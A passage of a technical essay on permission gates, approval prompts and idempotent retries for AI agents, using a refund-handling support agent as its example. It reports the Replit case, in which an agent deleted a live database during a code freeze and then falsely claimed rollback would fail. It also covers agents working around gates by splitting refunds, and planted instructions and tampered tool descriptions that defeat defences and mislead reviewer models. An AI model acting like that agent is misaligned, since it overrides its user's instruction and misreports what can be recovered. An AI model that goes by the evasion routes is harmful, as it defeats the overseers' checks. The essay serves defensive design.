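| Show all tools | 26 | 100% | 29,875 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 3,414 |
| Tools whose required facts exist | 1.51 | 75% | 2,464 |
| Next step towards the goal, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% | 1,252 |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 1,350 |

All five methods completed every task, but RACG's success rate fell to 89% with λ at 0.5, because it kept choosing a dangerous shortcut that its own authorisation check then blocked. Tests on seven real models showed the same contrast, with misuse in 25% of attacks when the filter ignored risk and in none under RACG. The extra authorisation steps raised average token use from 2,101 to 2,456 per task, about 17%.

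The zero follows from the design, provided that the harness rejects calls to the tools it hides from the model. The benchmark accounts for the 25%, because 20 of its 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. Iyer and Babu wrote all the tasks and attacks themselves and have not yet tested RACG on an independent benchmark.

Safety also depends on where the authorisation comes from. When planted text could set the authorising fact, attacks again succeeded in 25% of trials. If a customer's message could set `claim_approved`, she could make the refund tool appear by writing that an employee had approved her claim. Some of the benchmark's own authorisations also look generous. For example, reading a file establishes approval to delete it.

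Once a tool is visible, RACG doesn't check its arguments. The agent could use an approved claim for one lamp to refund the full $120, so the shop still needs the gate, although hiding tools leaves it less to check. The shop would also have to write and maintain a contract for every tool.

### Setting limits for each request

RATION, which Du and colleagues developed mainly at Perplexity, sets limits for each request instead of applying a fixed table to every task. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the request into rules. "Refund $40 for the broken lamp" could become a list of permitted charges, a maximum of $40 per refund and a maximum of $40 in total. Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules and blocks any that break them.

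RATION adds limits that the request doesn't mention. It sorts past requests into categories and, for each category, allows only the tools the agent used in those requests. It also records the number of calls and writes and the amount of text processed in each category, and sets a threshold for each measure at the 95th percentile. When a call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then multiplies the threshold by 1.5.

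If 95% of past refund tasks needed no more than four writes, the fifth write triggers a pause. The threshold then rises to 6, 9 and 13.5, so it slows unusual behaviour without capping it. Thresholds set this way also interrupt ordinary work, because about 5% of normal runs exceed each one by definition. With three such thresholds, between 5% and 15% of normal runs would pause at least once.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks with planted instructions, using GPT-5.4 for DTap and GPT-4.1 for the others:

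| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

Some of the 13 other defences stopped more attacks than RATION but disrupted ordinary work far more. One that restricted the available tools reduced the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack. RATION's rate on DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks, was 16.5%, so about one attack in six still succeeded.

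Most of the protection came from the limits in the request. On AgentDyn, checks on single calls cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%, limits on totals cut them to 9.1%, the list of permitted tools to 5.9%, and the thresholds to 1.4%. The thresholds also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, although the margins of error overlap. On the telecom part of DTap, the thresholds didn't reduce successful attacks.

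RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent on the telecom tasks, 2.17 million compared with 1.63 million. When attackers adapted their instructions to it, up to 15.7% of attacks on these tasks succeeded, compared with 6.4% before. Most of the successful attacks tampered with tool descriptions, and restoring the trusted descriptions reduced the success rate to 1.2%. The past runs came from other tasks in the same benchmarks, so they are probably a better guide than a real company's history would be for a new kind of request.

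RATION is also a problem for the support agent because it bases the limit on the request. That makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user is entitled to spend her own money. But the shop's requests come from customers, and if a customer asks for $120 for one lamp, RATION would set the limit at $120. The shop would have to take the limit from its own claim record.

RATION is also permissive with unfamiliar requests. A request that fits no category gets access to every tool and the highest thresholds of any category. The table-based gate instead treats anything unfamiliar as most dangerous. A shop could combine the two by using RATION's limits for known requests and asking an employee about the rest.

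### A split by where the tool acts

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an open-source framework for personal agents, uses a much simpler rule based on whether a tool is internal or external. Internal tools, such as memory search, run without approval. External tools, including file operations, calls to outside services and any MCP server the user installs, need the user's consent for every call.

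This rule needs no risk ratings, and new tools require approval by default. But it sorts tools by where they come from and what they reach, which doesn't always match how much harm they can do. The built-in tools that run without approval include one that sends messages outsiders can see. In the shop, an order lookup through the company's order service would count as external, so an employee would have to approve it just like a $4,000 refund. Someone using a personal agent in a chat window may tolerate this, but a support desk with thousands of orders could not.

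| Approach | Tool that nobody has rated | $120 refund on a $40 claim | Many small refunds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with a tier table | Asks | Asks, because it exceeds $100 | Asks once the total is too high | Rules for each tool |
| RACG | Stays hidden without a contract | Runs once the tool is visible | Run while the tool is visible | Contracts, and about 17% more tokens than a filter that ignores risk |
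| RATION | Blocked, unless the request fits no category | Blocked if the limit comes from the claim | Blocked by a total limit | Past runs, and about 33% more tokens than no defence |
| SemaClaw | Asks | Asks | Asks every time | A person's time on every external call |

### A live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, reported that a coding agent had deleted his live database. He was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code, and had told the agent to make no changes during a code freeze. The agent ran a database command anyway and erased records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin used one to recover the data.

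The freeze was an instruction to the model that nothing outside the model enforced. A forbid rule against writes to the live database would have stopped the command at the gate's first step. A context rule that raised any write to live data to R3 would have held it until Lemkin answered. SemaClaw's rule would also have required his approval, because the command acted on something outside the agent.

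Several other rules would have failed to stop the deletion. A notification would have reached Lemkin only afterward. A table that rated the command tool by its usual work could have let the call through as routine. RACG can hide a tool made for deleting databases, but it has to leave a general command tool visible for ordinary work. RATION's thresholds count calls, and one call was enough to do the damage. RATION's explicit rules could have helped if the model that reads the request had turned the freeze into a limit of zero writes.

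In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model acts as a classifier and treats an instruction like "don't deploy until I've reviewed this" as a reason to block. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the block can be lost if the instruction disappears when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

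A deny rule that matches particular text can miss a script that runs the same command under another name. But if the agent's credentials only open a test copy of the database, the command can't reach the live data, however the model writes it. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would separate development and production databases automatically.

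## How much protection does human approval give?

When the gate holds a call for approval, the protection depends on whether the employee who answers can tell a wrong call from a right one and looks closely enough to do so. In one test with more than 1,000 people, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose the agent wants to refund $120 for the single broken lamp. The amount is over $100, so the gate asks an employee. A prompt that reads "Allow refund for order 1042?" gives her nothing to object to. A better request contains the exact arguments, the effect in plain words, whether the shop can undo it, and why the agent wants it:

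| Part of the request | What the employee reads |
|---|---|
| Exact call | `refund_payment`, order 1042, $120, to the customer's card |
| Effect | The customer gets back the price of all three lamps |
| Can the shop undo it? | No, it would have to ask her to return the money |
| Agent's reason | "Customer reports a broken lamp" |
| Shop's record | Claim 17: one broken lamp, $40, no refund so far |

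The employee can spot the mistake by comparing the effect with the claim. Software should use the shop's own records to fill in every row except the agent's reason, because the agent may have misunderstood the case. The reason is useful, but it can also persuade the employee to approve a mistake. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company removes the agent's explanations from what its automatic reviewer reads, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

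The content of a request affects how many harmful calls people let through, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each one 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them harmful. Each volunteer worked with one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
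|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In one scenario, the user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks to send that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The last screen quotes the user's restriction and shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

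Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Reorganising them lowered harmful approvals by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. When the harm depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens. The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than a shop employee, who would rarely see a harmful request.

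Approval prompts often show too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of file damage by agents, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that displayed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run.

The employee also needs suitable options for responding to a call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let the reviewer edit a call as well as approve or reject it, so she could change $120 to $40 and approve the edited call. The harness has to pass the change back to the model, or the model may still send the customer a message promising $120.

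### How people respond to requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Such rates are consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests if two in 1,000 were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

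A controlled test gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although long sessions may have differed from short ones in other ways.

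The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer. A careful employee who handles the shop's money may catch much more than 13.6% of the dangerous calls, but she would need almost four times that rate to catch half of them.

Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. In the file-damage study, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

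Users may supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Watching and stepping in works for code that a developer can restore, but it works badly for a refund because the money has usually gone before anyone can interrupt.

Fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

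| How the assistant got permission | Average number of prompts | Extra actions approved when asked | All extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The participant set four rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The model in the middle row sent participants all seven extra actions and only three necessary ones for approval. Participants should therefore have refused most of what they saw, but they approved almost half of the extra actions. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions through prompts. Their 66.8% isn't strictly comparable with the other rates, because their own rules determined which prompts they saw.

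Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since a traveller can decide she wants the lounge pass after all. An employee approving refunds has less discretion and needs to see the shop's refund policy next to the request.

Effort doesn't guarantee a good review either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing an agent's work ran tests and inspected its output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

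### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls, two of them harmful, and an employee reviews them all. If she catches half of the harmful calls, she stops one on average. Now suppose risk tiers let 950 harmless calls run without review and send her the other 50, including both harmful ones. If she still catches half, she stops one on average, so reviewing fewer calls adds no protection unless she uses the time she saves to look more closely.

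The median review time with Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen was 33 seconds per request. At that rate, the reviewer would need 9.2 hours for 1,000 requests but only 28 minutes for 50. If she spent the full 9.2 hours on the 50 requests, she would have 11 minutes for each.

If h is the number of harmful calls, s the share of them that reach her, and c the share of those that she catches, then

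expected number of harmful calls stopped = h × s × c.

The 90% in this table is an assumption about how well she might do with a short list:

| Situation | Requests | Harmful calls among them | Catch rate | Harmful calls stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews everything | 1,000 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Tiers, same attention to each request | 50 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Tiers, closer attention | 50 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
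| Tiers, but one harmful call has a low tier | 49 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

The last row shows what a wrong tier costs. The harmful call with the low tier runs without review, and even a perfect reviewer could then stop only one of the two, as many as the employee stops on average when she reviews everything. For tiers to give more protection than a review of every call,

s × c(short list) > c(everything).

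If her catch rates are 90% and 50%, more than 56% of the harmful calls have to reach her. With the 17% and 5% rates from Anthropic's test, 30% would be enough. But at a 17% catch rate, she would stop an average of only about 0.34 of the two harmful calls, even if both reached her.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument by comparing a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second can be less safe because its routine requests use up attention that a dangerous request needs. Yan's results are a reason for caution, because a shorter list didn't make people refuse more. But each person saw at most 18 prompts, so the study could show little about fatigue.

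Claude Code's auto mode shows how a low risk rating reduces protection, because most edits to files in the project folder skip its classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it saw, and 81.0% of all unsafe actions went through. The share of unsafe actions that reached the classifier was therefore s = (1 − 0.810) / (1 − 0.703) ≈ 0.64, so about 36% never reached it. In cleanup tasks, where agents often edited files because the usual command was unavailable, 92.9% of unsafe actions went through.

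### Can a model review the requests instead?

Commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and permission decisions by a model, according to a survey by Michael and Roesner that *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the model considers the same call again and reasons step by step. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 ordinary calls by its own employees' agents and on 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far:

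| | Harmful actions missed | Ordinary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

If 1,000 calls included two harmful ones, the quick filter would flag about 85 harmless calls and 1.87 harmful ones on average. The second stage would reduce the number of harmless calls blocked to four and still stop 1.66 harmful ones. If an employee reviewed the 87 flagged calls instead, she would have to catch 89% of the harmful ones among them to stop as many. The error rates come from coding work, so they only illustrate the trade-off for a shop.

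OpenAI's reviewer for Codex examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives typical figures for use within the company. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, the agent would have asked the user to approve all 720 actions.

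The share of harmful actions that these reviewers miss depends heavily on the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| Anthropic's | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic's | Ambiguous requests by Ji and colleagues, actions it saw | 70.3% |
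| OpenAI's | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers three kinds of attack, and rises to 9.8% when the test also includes deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses were not serious. On the ambiguous requests, Anthropic's classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions.

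The best argument for automatic reviewers is that they don't get worse with fatigue. In the test with 1,053 people, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A person who sees only a few selected requests might add more protection.

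Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. His example of an attack that might succeed is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files before running its tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the program it starts steals data.

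In an outside firm's test, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the test is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An employee who tells the support agent to "sort out order 1042" has not approved a full refund.

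A reviewer can also lack the facts it needs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of coding tasks, each pair sharing a request and a command. In one task of each pair, the command started a program that deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. They tested a reviewer model with and without a report of the command's real effects. Their system, Caper, produces the report by running the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then keeps or discards the result depending on the decision.

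| What the reviewer model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks in which it blocked the command |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could reduce harm only by also blocking many harmless commands. A trial run, like Cordon's shadow state, works for files and local databases but not for card refunds.

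Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports 94.4% accuracy for predictions made with high confidence, and 66.9% for users with no earlier decisions to learn from. The study also found that people tend to grant agents more access than necessary, so a system that predicts their choices accurately will repeat that mistake.

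OpenAI, like Anthropic, doesn't present its reviewer as a guarantee. In OpenAI's own attack tests, Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. At the shop, a model could check refunds under $100 against the claim record and pass doubtful ones to an employee, who would still get every R3 call.

### When nobody answers

An approval request may get no answer because the employee is asleep, busy or behind. If 1,000 requests arrive each day and each takes 33 seconds, one person working eight hours can answer about 870. The other 130 join a backlog that grows every day. If risk tiers reduce the number of requests to 50 a day, the same person can answer them all in about half an hour.

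The simplest rule is for the agent to wait until someone answers. No money moves in the meantime, but the facts may change. If the agent asks for the $120 refund on Friday evening and a colleague settles the claim by phone on Saturday, approving the request on Monday would pay the customer twice. Requests should therefore expire, and an approval that arrives after that should have no effect. If the refund is still needed, the harness can send a new request with current facts.

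If calls run by default when an approval request expires, an attacker could get past the gate by sending a request at night or burying it among hundreds of others. Refusing the call is safer but also stops legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues tested a gate that blocks a call if it finds a violation or lacks the records to decide. With full records, the gate reduced the attack runs in which one agent did something unauthorised from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When some of the records were missing, completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7%.

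An agent that runs unattended has nobody to ask for approval. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs unattended in auto mode, it ends the run after the same number of blocked actions that would make it ask the user in an interactive session. Codex also stops after repeated denials.

The harness should tell the model that the request expired without a decision. If it reports only an error, the model may send the same call again or look for a way around the gate, such as issuing three refunds of $40. The gate's running total would stop the third, but the first two would already have gone out. Anthropic returns each denial with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In the lamp case, the safer path is a single $40 refund, which the claim record supports and the agent may issue without approval.

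## How do approvals, retries and keys work together?

Approvals and idempotency keys can each work as intended and still let the shop pay twice. Suppose an employee approves the $40 refund for the broken lamp. The shop's software then issues a single-use token, a string that lets the harness run one refund. The payment service pays, but its reply gets lost, and the agent asks for the refund again. The first token has been used, so the software issues a second one for the same approval. If the harness derives its idempotency key from the token, the second request carries a new key, and the customer receives another $40 even though the harness used each token only once.

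*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure semantic replay, in which one approval takes effect more often than the approver intended, although nobody reuses a token. The paper's remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the decision itself, so a repeated request leads back to that record. CapLease acts after the gate and doesn't judge whether a refund is justified.

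### How CapLease counts the uses of an approval

CapLease has to recognise a repeated request even when it comes with a new token or from a different worker. It therefore identifies an action by what the action does:

σ = (P_u, h_c, h_a, R)

P_u is the user on whose authority the action runs, h_c is a fingerprint of the operation, h_a is a fingerprint of all its arguments, and R is the target. In the lamp example, the user is the employee, the operation is `refund_payment`, the arguments are "$40 for claim 17", and the target is the original card charge.

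Before computing the fingerprints, software converts each call to a standard form, using rules that a programmer writes for each tool. The shop's rules could treat "40" and "40.00" as the same amount and ignore the wording of the reason. CapLease rejects any call whose meaning is ambiguous.

An approval then consists of three parts:

α = (σ, e_u, b)

The confirmation event e_u is one decision by one person about the action on her screen. The budget b is the number of times the action may happen, which is 1 for the lamp refund. A refund for a second broken lamp needs a second decision, so it gets its own record even if the amount is the same.

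The database allows only one record for each pair of σ and e_u. When the agent asks again, it gets the existing record and no additional use. The record also stores which agent may act and in which session, but these details aren't part of the action's identity, so a restart doesn't create a new use. If the agent delegates the refund to another agent, both agents share the same budget.

Each permitted use moves through three states:

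| State | What it means for the lamp refund | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The employee has approved, and the harness has sent nothing | The harness prepares the refund, or the employee withdraws her approval |
| Prepared | The harness may send the refund, and its key is fixed | The harness sends it, and resends it if necessary |
| Committed | The payment service has returned a receipt with the same key | Nothing, because the use is spent |

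The move from issued to prepared is one indivisible database operation. If two workers try to use the approval at the same moment, only one succeeds. The same step creates the idempotency key:

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

H is a hash function, ν is the record's identifier, j is the use number, and ‖ joins text. None of these inputs changes between attempts, so every retry carries the same key, even after a crash.

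*Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing agents' permissions, also ties an approval to one exact call and marks it as used before the tool runs. The approval stays used even if the tool fails. This prevents a second call under the same approval, but a failed refund then needs a new approval. After an interruption, CapLease instead resumes the prepared refund under its existing key.

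### Why the guarantee needs a service that honours keys

Let N_issue be the number of uses that CapLease makes available for an approval, N_admit the number it lets through to the tool, and N_effect the number of real effects. Xu and colleagues argue that

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b.

For the lamp, the unique record limits the uses issued to one, and the indivisible step limits the uses admitted to one. Real effects are also limited to one, provided the payment service treats all requests with the key k as a single request.

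If the service ignores keys, a customer can receive two refunds even though CapLease admitted only one. After a lost reply, the record stays marked as prepared, and recovery sends the refund again. CapLease counts this as the same use, but the service pays another $40. As with the intent log, better records can't prevent the second payment.

The proof also assumes that the database never loses or reverses a change, that the rules for standard forms are correct, and that one decision produces one confirmation event. A harness can easily break the last assumption. If it responds to the repeated call by showing the employee a new prompt, she may click "approve" again, thinking this will help the first refund go through. CapLease then has two valid decisions and allows two refunds. To prevent this, the harness must look for an unfinished record before it asks anyone for approval.

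### What the experiments found

To find out how often agents ask again, Xu and colleagues tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions. They combined each action with four uncertain outcomes and ran each combination three times per family, for 282 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 10,152 runs. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 4,036 of them, or 39.8%:

| What the agent experienced | Runs with an equivalent request |
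|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

Every run contained an uncertain outcome, so the 39.8% figure doesn't describe ordinary work. A repeated request is also not yet a duplicated action. When the software tracked only tokens, it refused every token that had already been used, but it issued a new one for all 4,036 repeated requests. CapLease issued no new tokens for repeated requests, and the legitimate first action always went through.

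A second experiment separated the question of whether an action is allowed from the question of how often it may happen. It used 282 workflows that each contained several kinds of failure. One of the controls was SUDP, an earlier protocol that gives each exact operation a single-use grant, which works much like a token. The table shows how often each failure got through:

| Control | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | Fresh token for an old decision | Same token used twice |
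|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Approval record only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The server ledger in the last row is an ordinary database that stores the same records and follows the same steps as CapLease. CapLease gives the program that runs the tool a signed copy of the approval's terms, while the ledger gives it only a reference and checks each step itself. The two protected equally well, which shows that the protection comes from the stored record. The shop can therefore use a table in its own database instead of a new kind of token. A signed copy is mainly useful when separate systems need to read the terms.

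The researchers also ran 12,000 crash tests, killing and restarting the software at twelve different points. No spent approval became usable again. No effect happened twice as long as the simulated service honoured keys, but duplicates appeared when it ignored them. The steps from issue to commit took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

The design should produce these zeros, so the tests mainly show that the prototype works as designed. The rules for standard forms are less certain, because someone has to write them for each tool. In 324 pairs of calls with the same effect, these rules reduced the share of missed matches from 13.9% to 0.9%. In another 324 pairs with different effects, they produced no false matches.

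#### When a tool's description is false

These protections cover only calls that the shop treats as risky. Xu and colleagues altered the descriptions of 74 tools from the AgentDojo benchmark, 27 of them high-risk. Software that relied on unsigned labels accepted all 27 high-risk tools when the labels understated their risk. Software that classified tools by name or description accepted all 27 when a generic wrapper hid what they did. Signed descriptions prevented both failures and still let all 47 harmless tools run inside wrappers.

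A signature proves only that a description hasn't changed since its author signed it. When the trusted description wrongly marked tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security cases (97%) ended in an unsafe action. If the shop mistakenly rated `refund_payment` as R0, the lowest tier, no employee would see the refund and there would be no approval record.

### Tying the approval to the exact call

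An approval can also fail because the call changes after the employee agrees to it. European payment rules address a similar problem by requiring the code that a customer uses to confirm an online payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this idea to agents. Its gateway stores the proposed call, builds the approval prompt from it and, after approval, runs only the stored version. If the agent sends different arguments, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing.

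Common agent software often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for it in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved call fixed, one kept it partly fixed, and four let it change before it ran. In five mechanisms, a single approval let an action run twice after the researchers rolled back the agent's saved state. Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem with single-use approvals. In both trials, a service that checked only an approval's signature accepted it again after a restore, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals refused it.

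An approval can also become invalid while the call stays the same, for example if the employee withdraws it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested whether agents notice this. The agents were told to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and the researcher altered one of these during the task. Without a notice of the alteration, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the numbers fell to one and zero. The agents could not have detected some of the silent alterations, so the result is mainly a reason to have software check the approval again.

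The two designs put that last check at different times. In CapLease, withdrawing approval has no effect once the refund is prepared, and recovery continues under the existing key. Santos-Grueiro wants the approval to be valid at the moment the effect happens. The difference matters after a timeout, because if the first request was lost, the retry moves the money. But the payment company can't see the shop's approvals. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use reservation with an expiry time, which can remain valid after a withdrawal until it expires. The shop can still stop resending the request if an employee withdraws her approval.

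### The $40 refund from proposal to receipt

On its own, the $40 lamp refund is R2, so it runs without approval and an employee gets a notification. But if the shop had already refunded the same customer $80 for a damaged rug that morning, the lamp refund would bring her total for the day to $120. That is over the $100 limit, so the lamp refund would become R3.

| Time | What happens | Approval record | Paid for the lamp |
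|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The model requests $40 for claim 17, and the harness finds no unfinished record for that claim | None | $0 |
| 14:00:01 | The gate raises the call from R2 to R3, stores it and asks an employee | None | $0 |
| 14:03:00 | The employee compares the call with the claim and approves it | Issued | $0 |
| 14:03:01 | The harness checks the approval, saves key K1 and sends the stored call | Prepared | $0 |
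| 14:03:02 | The payment service pays, but its reply never arrives | Prepared | $40 |
| 14:03:11 | The harness stops waiting and tells the model that the outcome is uncertain | Prepared | $40 |
| 14:03:13 | The model requests the refund again with a reworded reason, and the harness resends the stored call under K1 | Prepared | $40 |
| 14:03:14 | The service recognises K1 and returns its saved reply, which serves as the receipt | Committed | $40 |
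| 14:03:15 | The model tells the customer that her $40 is on its way | Committed | $40 |

At 14:03:13, the harness has to match the new call to the unfinished record before the gate checks it. Otherwise the gate would count another $40, bringing the day's total to $160, and require the employee's approval again. Her second approval would create a second record with a new key, and the customer would receive $80 for one lamp.

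If the harness crashes at 14:03:05, the record is still marked "prepared" when the harness restarts, so it resends the call under K1. For this to work, the shop has to store the record outside the agent's checkpoint.

The record also protects the shop's account of who approved what. Khan points out that two processes can use the same approval even when a key limits them to one effect. The customer would then have the right amount, but the shop's log would show that one approval was used twice. In the CapLease design, the second process can't use the approval because it can't move the record to "prepared".

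### What changes if the refund is $60?

Suppose the shop later decides to give the customer $20 for the inconvenience, and the model requests $60 for the lamp. Assume that the $40 has already gone out, and that no gate compares the new call with the approved one:

| Approval | Key | What happens to the $60 request | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The service rejects it, because K1 belongs to a $40 refund | $40 |
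| Old | New | The service pays $60 that nobody approved | $100 |
| New | Old | The service rejects it, despite the approval | $40 |
| New | New | The service pays an approved $60 | $100 |

The request needs a new approval because the employee agreed to $40, and the payment service has no record of what she agreed to. It needs a new key because the service uses K1 to identify the $40 refund.

In CapLease, a new refund amount leads to both a new approval and a new key. The amount changes the fingerprint of the arguments, so the request matches no existing approval. Approving it creates a new record, whose identifier produces a new key. If the harness computed the key only from the order, the claim number and the word "refund", the key would stay the same, so the shop would have to add the approval record's identifier to it.

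In the last row of the table, the customer still receives $40 too much, although both controls worked. The service treats the second request as a separate refund because it has a new key, but the employee may have meant $60 in total. The harness therefore has to find out whether the first refund was paid before it proposes another amount. If the $40 was paid, the harness should request $20, with its own approval and key. If the payment company confirms that the first request ended without a payment, the harness can request $60. While the outcome is unknown, it should request neither amount.

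### A retry policy by tier

The shop can now decide in advance what the harness should do after a timeout or another unclear reply. The following table is a worked policy for this shop, not a standard:

| Tier | Service honours the key | Service accepts no key |
|---|---|---|
| R0: read-only | Retry freely | Retry freely |
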